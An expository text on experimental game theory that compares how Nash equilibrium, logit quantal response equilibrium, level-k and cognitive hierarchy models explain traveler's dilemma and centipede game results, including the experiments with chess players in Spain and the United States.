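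Holt, one of the experimenters, reports in his textbook *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* that with a bonus of 80 cents, claims averaged about 120 in the first round and came close to 80 in the last four. With 50 cents, they started somewhat higher and also fell almost to 80. With 5 cents, they started at about 180, reached 196 in round 5 and stayed at about 190 or above after that. Claims in the 10-cent group also drifted upward. Over the ten rounds, claims moved to the equilibrium in some groups and further away from it in others, so inexperience cannot explain the high claims.

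The groups with bonuses of 20 and 25 cents were in between but in the wrong order, averaging 119 and 138 respectively over the last three rounds. Goeree and Holt report in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* that the overall effect of the bonus is significant at the 1% level despite this reversal.

A class at the University of Virginia later played with both a small and a large bonus, so differences between groups cannot explain the change in claims. Ten two-person teams started with a bonus of 10 cents. Their claims averaged 137 in the first round and 146 in the tenth, when they still ranged from 110 to 200. The bonus then rose to 50 cents for ten more rounds, and claims fell to 80 after the first several rounds.

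One of these teams opened with the equilibrium claim of 80, and its opponent claimed 195. Over the first four rounds, the team would have earned 360 cents by claiming 80 every time and 489 cents by claiming 200 every time, even after paying the penalty in all four rounds. In an online version with the same 10-cent bonus, visitors played against claims that law students had made earlier, which averaged around 180. A Nobel Prize-winning economist who kept to claims near 130 earned about 25% less than the law student who had faced the same opponents.

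### The gain from claiming one unit more

To see why the bonus matters, suppose a player raises a claim from x to x + 1. The effect on that player's payoff depends on the other player's claim.

| The other player claims | Payoff from x | Payoff from x + 1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than x | Other's claim − Δ | Other's claim − Δ | 0 |
| Exactly x | x | x − Δ | −Δ |
| Exactly x + 1 | x + Δ | x + 1 | 1 − Δ |
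| More than x + 1 | x + Δ | x + 1 + Δ | 1 |

Let p(x) be the probability that the other player claims x. Weighting each change by its probability and adding up gives the expected gain from the higher claim:

P(other claims more than x) − Δ × [p(x) + p(x + 1)].

The first term is the extra cent the player collects whenever the other player has claimed more. The second is the risk of losing the bonus or incurring the penalty, which arises only when the other player's claim is x or x + 1.

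In the Nash equilibrium, each player in effect knows what the other will claim. If the other player is certain to claim 150, going from 149 to 150 changes the payoff by 1 − Δ. That is a loss of 1 cent if Δ is 2 and a loss of 79 cents if Δ is 80, but the best response is 149 in both cases, so the Nash prediction stays the same. (If Δ were less than 1, matching the other player would pay more than undercutting, and any claim made by both players would be an equilibrium.)

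When the other player's claims are spread out, p(x) and p(x + 1) are small, and the size of Δ determines which term is larger. If the other player picks at random from the 121 possible claims, raising a claim from x to x + 1 changes the average payoff by (200 − x − 2Δ)/121 cents. With Δ = 5, going from 80 to 81 gains 0.9 cents, and each further increase raises the average payoff until the claim reaches 190. A claim of 190 earns 135 cents on average, compared with 85 for a claim of 80. With Δ = 80, every increase lowers the average payoff, and a claim of 190 earns 73 cents, compared with 159 for a claim of 80.

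In a logit QRE, the gain determines how likely each claim is relative to the one below it:

p(x + 1) / p(x) = exp(λ × gain).

Changing Δ changes all of these ratios and therefore the distribution of claims, which in turn changes the gains. This feedback pushes claims up when Δ is small, but when Δ is large and claims are concentrated at low values, claiming more reduces a player's expected payoff.

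### Predicted and observed averages

Holt shows this process with a spreadsheet that allows only 13 claims, from 80 to 200 in steps of 10. The bonus is 10 cents, and λ is 0.1 with payoffs measured in cents. The calculation starts at the Nash equilibrium, with a player who is sure that the other will claim 80. Matching that claim earns 80 cents. Any higher claim, from 90 to 200, earns 70, so a player who errs is as likely to claim far too much as slightly too much. The logit rule gives 80 a probability of 18% and each of the 12 higher claims about 7%, for an average of 133. The logit response to this distribution of claims averages 166, and after two more rounds the average settles at 178. With a bonus of 50 cents, the process settles near the bottom of the range.

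Capra and colleagues estimated the noise in their data at 8.3 cents, with a standard error of 0.5, which corresponds to a λ of 0.12 when payoffs are measured in cents. At this level of noise, an option that pays 8.3 cents less than another is a little over a third as likely to be chosen. The table compares the average claims predicted from this single estimate with those of the experienced players. The calculation treats claims as continuous rather than as whole cents, which makes almost no difference to the averages.

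| Bonus Δ (cents) | Best claim against a random player | Average claim in the QRE | Observed average, last three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 190 or 191 | 183 | 195 |
| 10 | 180 or 181 | 174 | 186 |
| 20 | 160 or 161 | 149 | 119 |
| 25 | 150 or 151 | 133 | 138 |
| 50 | 100 or 101 | 95 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 88 | 81 |

The QRE misses the observed average claims by a mean of 13 cents, compared with 54 for the Nash prediction. It correctly predicts the direction of the bonus's effect and explains why the same people could approach the Nash equilibrium with one bonus and stay far from it with another. Goeree and Holt also found that the distributions of claims in the last five rounds, as well as the averages, were close to those of a logit equilibrium. They explain the changes from round to round with a separate learning model, in which players update their beliefs about others and respond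 with some error.

The errors in the table are systematic, though: people claimed more than predicted with the two smallest bonuses and less with the two largest. Assuming more precise choices would bring the predictions for large bonuses closer to 80, but could not fix those for small bonuses. No value of λ gives an average claim above about 188 with a 5-cent bonus, or above about 175 with a 10-cent bonus. If nearly everyone claimed close to 200, undercutting would be so profitable that the model would predict lower claims. So something besides payoff-sensitive noise probably kept claims near 200.

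The estimate of λ also does not carry over from one game to another. A λ of 0.12 per cent is 12 per dollar, while the estimates for the centipede games of 1992 ranged from about 0.6 to 3.3 per dollar. People seem to have paid more attention to a cent when the whole range of claims was $1.20 than when they could win $25.60. (Compte calculates distributions for several bonus sizes without fitting λ to the claims at all.)

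### When people play only once

Players in a ten-round experiment can learn what others tend to claim. Goeree and Holt removed that opportunity by having 50 economics students at the University of Virginia play the game once with a bonus of 5 cents and once with a bonus of 180 cents, with other one-shot games in between. Claims could range from 180 to 300 cents. With the large bonus, close to 80% of the students chose the Nash claim of 180, and the average claim was 201. With the small bonus, about the same proportion chose the top of the range, and the average was 280.

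The bonus therefore has a strong effect before anyone has gained experience. This is hard to explain as equilibrium play, because people who play once have no obvious way to learn how others choose. Goeree and Holt instead proposed noisy introspection, in which people reason about what others will do and become less certain with each further step. The marginal gain has the same effect here, because the size of the bonus matters even to a player who has only a vague idea of the other's claim.

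Two other theories predict the switch from 180 to 300 without assuming noisy choices. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) identifies claims that are likely to attract attention by their regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best reply would have earned. With a bonus of 180, a claim of 180 earns at most 119 cents less than the best reply, while any claim above 181 can earn 359 cents less. With a bonus of 5, claims from 290 to 300 have the smallest maximum regret, 9 cents. In Capraro's *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2013), cooperation becomes harder as the bonus grows. The model predicts claims of 296 or 297 with the small bonus and 180 with the large one.

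Results with extreme bonuses can't distinguish these explanations from noisy introspection, but results with the intermediate bonuses used in 1999 give some evidence on regret. With claims from 80 to 200 and a bonus of 50, any claim from 100 to 200 minimizes the greatest possible regret, at 99 cents. This fits the average claim of a little over 120 in the first round, but not the average of 85 in the last three. A player who considers only the worst possible regret has no reason to respond to others' claims, but the players in this group clearly responded to them.

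### Game theorists and altruists

In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (2005), Becker, Carter and Naeve tested whether people claim 100 in the original $2-to-$100 game because they don't see the argument for claiming 2. They invited members of the Game Theory Society to play with a $2 bonus. Capraro reports that 38 of the 45 who submitted a single claim chose 90 or more, and at least 28 chose 97 or more. About one in five players chose 100, although 99 dominates it.

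These players knew how to find the Nash equilibrium, so a failure to understand it can't explain their claims. They also had good reason not to play it, since a claim of 2 could earn at most $4, while a claim of 90 earned at least $90 against each of those 38 opponents. Level-k reasoning can describe this behavior, provided that a low level reflects a belief that others will stop reasoning early rather than an inability to reason further. QRE can describe it too, except for the claims of 100, which any quantal response model predicts will be rarer than claims of 99.

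Altruism could also produce high claims, because the total that two travelers receive is always twice the lower claim. The formula for the marginal gain shows how much altruism this would take. Suppose each player values a dollar for the other at α dollars of their own. Raising a claim by one unit then has an expected value of

(1 + α) × P(other claims more than x) − (1 − α) × Δ × [p(x) + p(x + 1)].

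This makes players behave like selfish players facing a bonus of only Δ × (1 − α)/(1 + α). Without noise, they stop undercutting each other only if this reduced bonus is 1 or less, which requires α to be at least 1/3 when Δ is 2, 2/3 when Δ is 5, and 79/81 when Δ is 80. An α of 1/3 is plausible for friends, and perhaps for members of a small professional society. Strangers facing a bonus of 5 would have to be very altruistic to stop undercutting.

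A little altruism could still improve a noisy model. If α is 0.2, a bonus of 5 has the same effect as a bonus of 3.3 for selfish players, and the highest average claim that QRE can reach rises from about 188 to 192. Similarly, adding a few altruists to agent QRE improved its fit to the 1992 centipede data without replacing the noise.

In *Interaction of Reasoning Ability and Distributional Preferences in a Social Dilemma*, Baader and Vostroknutov (2017) measured students' reasoning ability and their preferences about how money should be divided. They recruited from economics and other subjects to get a wide range of both. The economics students reasoned better and favored the division with the largest total, while the others favored the one that gave the most to the worse-off person. Baader and Vostroknutov find that both preferences and ability help explain the students' claims. Their explanation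 uses an equilibrium in which players don't know each other's type, and students with low reasoning ability deviated from this equilibrium.

### Separate bonuses for each player

When both players face a larger bonus, each has two reasons to lower their claim. Their own bonus and penalty have grown, and they may expect the other player to claim less. Becchetti, Basu and Stanca (2011), in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, separated these reasons by testing all four combinations of a small or large bonus for each player.

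The bonus in the marginal-gain formula is the player's own. The opponent's bonus affects a player's claim only by changing what the opponent claims. Through this effect, QRE predicts that a larger bonus for the opponent lowers the player's claim.

Raising the opponent's bonus significantly reduced claims when a player's own bonus was small, but had no significant effect when the player's own bonus was large. As a result, raising a player's own bonus explained the whole fall in claims when both bonuses went up. QRE can accommodate this because players whose own bonus is large are already likely to claim little and can't go much lower.

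Players' expectations of each other are harder to reconcile with QRE. Becchetti and colleagues also compared the claims people expected with the claims people made, and the two did not match when the players had different bonuses. An equilibrium model, noisy or not, requires them to match. People evidently responded to their own incentives more accurately than they predicted how others would respond to theirs, as one would expect if they reasoned only a step or two ahead. Becchetti and colleagues attribute most of the changes in claims between treatments to risk aversion. A high claim is a gamble that the other player will also claim a high amount, and a larger bonus increases the loss if the gamble fails.

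### Gains and losses

In *Cooperating over losses and competing over gains*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) presented the same possible earnings as either gains or losses. In one treatment, players claimed between €3 and €8. In the other, they received €11 in cash at the start, claimed between −€8 and −€3, and paid back their losses. The bonus was €3 in both. Players chose claims in 10-cent steps and had a new anonymous partner each round, for five rounds in one set of sessions and ten in another.

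In the early rounds, claims were up to €1.42, or 42%, higher when players stood to lose money. Claims eventually converged to the Nash equilibrium in both treatments. A standard QRE predicts no difference between the treatments, because adding €11 to every payoff leaves the logit probabilities unchanged. To fit the result, the model would need a different λ for losses or a different way of valuing money.

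Ispano and Schwardmann considered whether losses might make people more willing to take risks, more altruistic, or more prone to mistakes. They fitted a cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k in which each level responds to a mixture of all the lower ones. The players' claims were consistent with more mistakes combined with either more risk-taking or more altruism, so the game alone was not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

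They therefore measured these characteristics separately. People took more risks and made more strategic mistakes when facing losses, but they were no more generous in a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another. People who took more risks or made more mistakes also tended to claim more in the traveler's dilemma, while generosity was not associated with claims. Noise and attitudes to risk explain this result better than social preferences do.

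A further treatment reduced the bonus to €0.50. Against a random opponent, the best claim is €3 when the bonus is €3, so mistakes can only raise claims. When the bonus is €0.50, the best claim is about €7, so mistakes will mostly lower them. If people make more mistakes when facing losses, losses should therefore raise claims with the larger bonus and lower them with the smaller one. With the smaller bonus, claims rose for both gains and losses, and were slightly higher for gains. The model had predicted the average claims using only its estimates from the €3 games. Altruism would have raised claims under either bonus, so this reversal is further evidence against it.

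### Where people start reasoning

A level-k model needs an assumption about level 0, the naive player from whom the reasoning starts. In most experiments several assumptions lead to the same prediction, but in the traveler's dilemma the prediction depends on which one is used. If level 0 claims the highest amount allowed, level 1 claims one unit less and level 2 two units less, whatever the bonus Δ is. If level 0 claims the middle of the range, the higher levels undercut that claim in the same way, again regardless of the bonus. If level 0 chooses at random, level 1 should claim about 2Δ below the top, so the prediction depends heavily on the bonus.

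Tong (2020) used this difference in a chapter written with David Freeman, part of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics*, a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University. Sixty people each played 30 games without learning any results until the end. The bonus was 5 for the first ten games, 20 for the next ten and 5 again for the last ten. Each set of ten used the same ten ranges of claims, such as 20 to 120 or 80 to 200. Varying the range let Tong and Freeman distinguish someone who always claimed the maximum from someone who favored a particular number.

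Average claims were 0.60 when the bonus was initially 5, 0.48 when it was 20, and 0.62 when it returned to 5, on a scale from 0 (the lowest claim allowed) to 1 (the highest). But claims were heavily concentrated at three points, with 21% exactly at the top of the range, 19% exactly at the bottom and 6% exactly in the middle.

A QRE has a smooth distribution and can't produce isolated peaks like these. The peak at the highest claim is a particular problem because that claim is dominated by the one just below it. Level-k models with any of the three starting points don't explain this peak either, because everyone above level 0 should undercut.

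Tong and Freeman then looked for the model that best described each person.

| Best description | People |
| --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium, or always choosing the bottom | 16 |
| QRE | 1 |
| Reasoning that starts from the top | 11 |
| Reasoning that starts from the middle | 8 |
| Reasoning that starts from random choice | 1 |
| Choosing the top, without further reasoning | 14 |
| Choosing the middle, without further reasoning | 8 |
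| Choosing at random | 1 |

QRE was the best-fitting model for only one person. Random choice, or reasoning that starts from it, fitted best for only two, although researchers usually assume that level-0 players choose at random. This is strong evidence against QRE as a description of individuals playing without feedback. It is weaker evidence about experienced players, because nobody in this experiment could learn what others did, and playing 30 similar games in a row may encourage people to settle on a simple rule.

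The simple rule of claiming the maximum also cost players very little when the bonus was 5. With claims from 80 to 200, claiming 200 instead of 190 against a random opponent loses less than half a unit on average, or about 4 Canadian cents at the experiment's exchange rate. People who did this may have considered the incentives and decided the difference was too small to matter. Their choices would also explain why average claims in the 1999 experiment were higher than QRE allows for small bonuses. But simple rules and undercutting from a fixed starting point don't depend on the bonus, and average claims fell when it rose to 20, so the explanation has to include some sensitivity to the size of payoffs.

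### Moving first without being seen

The most recent experiment keeps the bonus constant and changes only the order of moves. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, had 108 people at the Claremont Colleges in California play the game once simultaneously and once in sequence. In the sequential version, the second player knew that the first had already made a claim but not what it was. Claims ran from 4 to 8 units in steps of 0.5, and the bonus was 1. Participants also played two versions of a trust game and learned no results until they had finished all four games.

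Players have the same information in both versions, so neither Nash equilibrium nor QRE predicts that timing will affect claims. The experimenters also considered that first movers might act as if the second mover could see their claim. Such a player would expect to be undercut regardless and would therefore claim the maximum of 8.

First movers did the opposite, claiming 5.57 on average, compared with 6.14 for second movers. Of the first movers, 37% chose the Nash claim of 4, compared with 15% of second movers and 26% of participants in the simultaneous version. The same people claimed 0.27 less when moving first than when moving simultaneously, while second movers' claims barely changed.

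Capra, Holt and Lin conclude that moving first made people think more strategically. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The difference between first and second movers has a p-value of 0.039, and the change in first movers' own claims is significant only in a one-sided test. If the effect is real, how much people reason can depend on details of a game that don't change its payoffs or information. A QRE could reproduce the effect only by using a different λ for first movers, and the theory doesn't explain why λ would differ.

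Averaged over both roles, claims were almost the same in the simultaneous version (5.94) and the sequential one (5.86). With nine possible claims and a bonus worth two steps, the best replies to a random opponent are 6 and 6.5, so even in this experiment the average was close to what would be expected from the marginal gain.

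## What a quantal response model rules out, 2000 to 2008

A logit QRE has only one adjustable number, but fitting the experiments so far seems to require different values of it in different games, and perhaps for losses or for first movers. With each additional value, the model can fit more behavior but rules out less. It rules out nothing if researchers can adjust the errors freely enough.

### Multiplying the payoffs

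With a fixed λ, logit QRE predicts that multiplying all the payoffs by a constant will change how people play, while Nash equilibrium predicts no change. Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this in 2000 with games like the one below. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time, which makes the column player indifferent, and the column player chooses Left one time in ten, which makes the row player indifferent. A second game quadrupled the column player's payoffs, and a third quadrupled everyone's. The Nash equilibrium is the same in all three, but the logit predictions are not. This is what they would be with a λ of 1 per unit of payoff:

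| Game | Chance of Up | Chance of Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original payoffs | 89% | 31% |
| Column player's payoffs × 4 | 69% | 18% |
| All payoffs × 4 | 74% | 13% |

When column players have more at stake, they respond more sharply to the row players' preference for Up and choose Left less often, which removes much of Up's advantage.

The experiment gave little support to these predictions, because choices depended much less on the scale of payoffs than a fixed λ implies. A single λ for both roles also fitted poorly. Letting λ differ between players improved the fit significantly, but a model with two values of λ can match more patterns than a model with one.

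### Errors that can explain anything

The logit rule assumes one particular distribution for the random errors in players' estimates of expected payoffs, while the general form of QRE allows others, as long as the errors average zero. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that if researchers can choose any such distribution, QRE can reproduce any pattern of choices in any normal-form game (one in which players choose their strategies simultaneously), provided that every option has some chance of being chosen.

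In the cut-down traveler's dilemma with claims of 2 and 3, for example, suppose that 90% of travelers write 3, although 2 always pays more. Against such travelers, a claim of 3 earns $2.70 on average and a claim of 2 earns $3.80. Now suppose that people judge the claim of 2 correctly but misjudge the claim of 3. With probability 0.9 they overvalue it by $2, so it seems to be worth $4.70 and they write 3. With probability 0.1 they undervalue it by $18, so it seems to be worth less than nothing and they write 2. These errors average zero, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. Travelers therefore write 3 with probability 0.9, the same rate used to calculate the expected payoffs, so the pattern is a QRE.

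Even if the two claims are equally hard to judge, so that their errors have identical distributions, the errors can produce the same result if they are not independent. For example, the errors could come from a dial marked from −10 to 10, with the two ends joined. A random spin gives the error for the claim of 2, and the error for the claim of 3 is always two units further round. Each error is equally likely to fall anywhere on the dial. But the error for 3 is higher by 2 in 90% of spins, and lower by 18 in the rest, when it has passed the join. The difference between the errors is the same as before, so the choices are too.

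With more options, the proof for independent errors puts the options in order and uses errors so large that the first option with a positive error always looks best. To produce shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first option's error must be positive half the time. The second option's error must be positive 60% of the time, so that it is chosen in 60% of the remaining cases, or 30% overall. The third option is chosen in the other 20%.

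Haile and colleagues argued that a good fit in a single game, however many times people play it, is evidence for QRE only if the assumptions about errors rule out other results. They did not conclude that QRE is wrong. The logit rule does exclude some results. In a game with three options, two probabilities describe a player's choices, and varying λ usually produces only a curve of the possible combinations. How much this excludes depends on the game.

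### Better options more often

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replied to an earlier draft of this argument. They placed four conditions directly on how choices respond to payoffs, instead of choosing a distribution of errors. Here u(k) is the expected payoff of option k, and P(k) is the probability that the player chooses it.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
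| --- | --- | --- |
| Interiority | Every option has some chance | P(k) > 0 |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in payoffs never make the probabilities jump | P(k) is a continuous and differentiable function of the payoffs |
| Responsiveness | Raising one option's payoff, with the others unchanged, makes that option more likely | ∂P(k)/∂u(k) > 0 |
| Monotonicity | A better option is more likely than a worse one | u(j) > u(k) implies P(j) > P(k) |

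A regular QRE is an equilibrium in which every player's choice rule meets these conditions. Continuity and monotonicity together also imply that options with equal payoffs are equally likely to be chosen.

Monotonicity rules out the example in which 90% of travelers write 3. In the original Up-Down game above, if column players choose Left 30% of the time, Up pays 2.7 on average and Down pays 0.7, so monotonicity requires row players to choose Up more than half the time. It therefore rules out a result of 40% Up and 30% Left, whatever formula describes the noise.

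Under regular QRE, row players can't choose Up less than 50% of the time in this game. If they did, Left would be the better choice for column players, who would choose it more than half the time. But Up would then pay far more than Down, so row players would have to choose Up more often than Down. Similar reasoning keeps Left between 10% and 50%. Regular QRE therefore allows only a fifth of all possible combinations of Up and Left frequencies.

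Goeree and colleagues studied a similar game in which the loser pays 1 instead of getting nothing, and found that regular QRE allows only a sixth of the combinations. If the payoff of 9 falls to 0, the allowed combinations move to another area, and the two areas meet only where both players choose 50-50. This holds even if the errors change between the two games. They also proved that, under regular QRE, raising the row player's payoff for Up and Left must make Up more common. Nash equilibrium predicts no such effect, but experimenters have repeatedly observed it.

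Monotonicity is still an assumption about how people behave. It holds if the errors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the options' labels leaves the errors' joint distribution unchanged. It can fail if some options are harder to judge than others. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3 and normally distributed errors that are much larger for the first option. If the standard deviation is about 3.2 for that option and 0.1 for the others, a player picks the best option about 74% of the time, the worst about 26%, and the middle one almost never. They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way, but one version of the 11-20 game does produce a pattern that violates monotonicity.

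The four conditions also allow choice rules that handle changes of scale differently. When payoffs are positive, the probability of choosing an option can be proportional to its expected payoff raised to some power. With a power of 1, options worth 1 and 2 have probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, and so do options worth 100 and 200. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, the worse option has a probability of 27% in the first case and practically zero in the second. The power rule's weakness is that adding a fixed payment to every option changes its predictions, which does not happen under the logit rule.

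A more recent argument for the logit rule does not depend on convenience. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, consider people who play two unrelated games at once and earn the sum of the payoffs. They require that playing each game separately be one possible solution, and that options with lower expected payoffs be less likely. These requirements lead to Nash equilibrium or logit QRE. The logit rule meets the first requirement because exp(λ × (a + b)) equals exp(λ × a) times exp(λ × b), so the probabilities for the two games multiply, as they should for independent choices. This argument gives the logit rule a more principled basis but does not correct its predictions about scale.

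At the other extreme, Goeree and Louis kept little more than the ranking of options in *M Equilibrium* (2018). Players must choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, and their beliefs must imply the same ranking. The theory predicts a set of possible results rather than one, and *S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that this set can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

### Players who underestimate each other

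If precision varies between people, a model must also specify what they believe about each other's precision. In one of the models from 2000, everyone assumed that the others were exactly like themselves. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) developed a more general framework in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*. In heterogeneous QRE, each player has their own λ, and everyone knows how these values are distributed in the population. Players do not know a particular opponent's λ, so they respond to the average behavior of all types. If everyone has the same λ, this becomes ordinary logit QRE.

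In truncated QRE, each player believes that no one is more precise than some limit, which rises with the player's own precision. This belief could be overconfidence. The limit also avoids a problem, since players who could work out what a more precise player would do might well do it themselves.

Truncated QRE turns into cognitive hierarchy in two steps. First, give level 0 a λ of zero, level 1 a λ of γ, level 2 a λ of 2γ, and so on, and let players recognize only the levels below their own. They judge the relative numbers at those levels correctly. If 20% of people are at level 0 and 40% at level 1, someone at level 2 believes that a third of the others are at level 0 and two-thirds at level 1. Then let γ grow without limit. Level 0 still chooses at random, but everyone else now best-responds to these false beliefs, as in a cognitive hierarchy. (The standard version also assumes that the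 levels follow a Poisson distribution, so a single number, the average level, describes the whole population.)

In the traveler's dilemma with a 5-cent bonus and claims from 80 to 200 cents, a level 1 player best-responds to random claims by choosing, say, 190. A level 2 player expects a mixture of random claims and claims of 190, and chooses 189. With a finite γ, claims at both levels would be spread out, more widely at level 1. Departures from Nash equilibrium come from noisy choices in QRE, from mistaken beliefs in cognitive hierarchy, and can come from both in truncated QRE.

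### One game or many

In the cut-down traveler's dilemma, a logit QRE with the right λ can exactly match any share of 3s below one-half. A perfect fit would therefore show only that fewer than half the travelers chose 3, the worse claim, which regular QRE requires anyway. A good fit means more in a game with many options, because one λ has to fit the whole distribution. Even then, it shows only that the model can describe the behavior, and other models may describe it just as well.

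Rogers and colleagues compared the models in 17 games. Seventy-four undergraduates at Caltech and UCLA played each game once. The researchers first fitted the models to each game separately, then to all the games with the same parameters. The table shows how much each model's log-likelihood exceeded that of random choice. A perfect match to the observed shares would score 274.

| Model | Separate parameters for each game | Same parameters for all games |
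| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 226 | 90 |
| Logit QRE | 195 | 137 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 197 | 146 |
| Truncated QRE | 236 | 165 |

Cognitive hierarchy easily beats logit QRE if its average level can vary between games, but does much worse if one level must fit every game. The estimated average level ranged from 0 to almost 14 across games, which is implausible for the same people in the same session. In one game, 63% of players chose the equilibrium strategy, and QRE predicted 64%. Cognitive hierarchy could do no better than random choice there, because no chain of best responses starting from random play leads to that strategy.

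QRE also mispredicted play in a game that resembled the Up-Down game but listed Down twice and Right twice. QRE gives each copy its own share of the errors, and predicted that only 51% of row players would choose Up. In fact 78% did, close to the 73% that cognitive hierarchy predicted. Truncated QRE has the best score in both columns, partly because it has two parameters while cognitive hierarchy and logit QRE have one each. Letting precision differ between players, while keeping their beliefs accurate, did not significantly improve the fit in any single game.

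Haile and colleagues had also proposed a way to compare games without choosing a formula for the errors. It assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change. With two options, QRE then predicts that people won't choose an option less often when its advantage grows. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) extended this idea to games with more options and tested it on 96 students in four card-matching games. The pooled choices contradicted QRE, but for more than half of the students individually, the test could not reject it. That may be because people differ, as heterogeneous QRE assumes, although the individual tests also had far less data. People may also make larger errors when more money is at stake, so a rejection could mean that the error distribution changed rather than that QRE is false.

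The noise estimate for the 1999 traveler's dilemma also had to work across several games, but it used data from all six bonus sizes, just as the common parameters for the 17 games used data from all 17. Estimating the parameters in some games and predicting behavior in others, as researchers did in 2017 with rearranged 11-20 games, is a harder test, because flexibility that only helps a model fit the first set of choices doesn't improve its predictions of the second.

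## The centipede game after 2009: who plays, and how choices are recorded

### Chess players in Spain and the United States

If people pass in the centipede game because they reason badly or expect others to, players trained to think many moves ahead should take sooner, especially against each other. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) tested this with highly ranked chess players. They used the six-move game of 1992 with payoffs ten times as large. Player 1 could take $4 on the first move and leave player 2 with $1, and if nobody took, the two would end up with $256 and $64. Player 1 took at the first move in 69% of pairs. Among Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, the rate was 100%.

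The data file covers 211 pairs at tournaments in Spain, according to the teaching page *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020). All 26 Grandmasters who moved first took immediately, as did 22 of 29 International Masters and 11 of 15 Federation Masters, the next two titles down. The rate was about 61% for the other 141 first movers and 7.5% among students.

The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* also describes laboratory sessions in which people played the game ten times. Pairs of chess players soon reached the equilibrium, while pairs of students stayed far from it. When students played against chess players, the first player took immediately ten times as often as when students played each other, which suggests that people adjust their play to their opponent.

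In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the tournament experiment in the United States with the same payoffs and got nearly the opposite result. They recruited 206 players at two tournaments in 2008. Only 3.9% of the 102 pairs who played the centipede game ended it at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so. Almost 45% of games reached move 5. Of the players who chose at move 6, 37% passed, which cost them $64.

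The same people also played race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because any reply leaves a total from 91 to 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. In a harder version, players add a number from 1 to 10, and the winning totals are 89, 78 and so on down to 1. Race to 100 requires backward induction, but unlike in the centipede game, players have no reason to care what their opponent believes or whether the opponent is generous.

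In the easier version, 57% of pairs had a player who reached 10 and made no mistakes after that. In the harder version, only 13% had a player who started from 1 and made no mistakes. Of the fifteen people who played both versions perfectly, ten moved first in the centipede game. All ten passed at the first move, and an inability to reason backward can't explain why.

### What could explain the difference

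Levitt and colleagues copied the Spanish tournament design closely but not exactly. The American players faced the same partner in the centipede game and both races. This probably made little difference, because nobody knew in advance that there would be more games, and only 1.9% of the pairs who played the centipede game first ended it at the first move. The Spanish players also knew that they were facing another chess player, while the Americans knew only that someone in another room was getting the same instructions, although at a chess tournament they could easily have guessed that this person played chess too.

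Levitt and colleagues suggest that their players saw the game as a chance to cooperate. Tournament players sometimes agree on a draw in advance or arrange to split their winnings. One grandmaster said of his unseen opponent, "This man is my friend. I can trust him." But chess players in Spain presumably know about such arrangements too, so this does not explain why the two groups behaved so differently.

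Each group's expectations of its opponents may matter more than its skill. The Americans who passed at the first move earned an average of $44.85, compared with $4 for taking. Even in Spain, passing was worthwhile for player 1 if player 2 was at least one-in-seven likely to pass too. The 11 International and Federation Masters who passed at move 1 earned an average of $5.82, because three of their opponents also passed and let them take $16. Eleven games are too few to show that the Grandmasters should have passed, but a little doubt that their opponents would take at the next move would have justified it.

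Agent QRE cannot match both results with a single value of the precision λ. With λ at 0.61 per dollar, the estimate from the six-move games of 1992, it predicts that 61% of player 1s will take at the first move when the payoffs are ten times as large, close to the Spanish rate. But no value of λ brings this prediction below 23%, so selfish players who differ only in how noisy their choices are can't produce the American rate of 3.9%. Matching the 37% who passed at the last move would require a λ of about 0.008 per dollar, and then almost half of player 1s would take at the first move. Some of the American players must have had another reason to pass, such as generosity or trust.

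### Level-k reasoning about when to take

Low levels of reasoning can also lead people to pass at the first move. Suppose level 0 tosses a coin at every move of the six-move game of 1992. Against this opponent, player 1 at level 1 does best by always passing, and player 2 at level 1 does best by waiting until move 6. Player 1 at level 2 expects player 2 to take at move 6 and therefore takes at move 5. Player 2 at level 3 expects that and takes at move 4. Player 1 must reason several levels higher to take at the first move.

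When the two shares always total $3.20, the same reasoning ends the game much earlier. A level 1 player takes at move 3 as player 1 and at move 2 as player 2, and a level 2 player takes at move 1 as player 1. So the levels can explain why people passed for much longer when the total was growing, without assuming that anyone wanted to increase it.

Kawagoe and Takizawa compared level-k models with agent QRE, using first-round play from their own and earlier experiments. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that the level-k models fitted better when the total payoff grew, even though the agent QRE model included altruists, and about equally well when the total was constant. In level-k models, passing at move 1 is the best response for low-level players, which can explain why nobody took there in the first round of the 1992 experiment. Agent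 QRE predicts too much taking at that move.

### Sixteen games that separate the explanations

Kawagoe and Takizawa compared models by how well each described all players. Iriberri and colleagues asked whether different people follow different models. The standard games are poorly suited to answering this because most models predict late taking in the 1992 game and early taking in the constant-total game. So the team used both games and added 14 others, chosen to make the models' predictions differ as much as possible.

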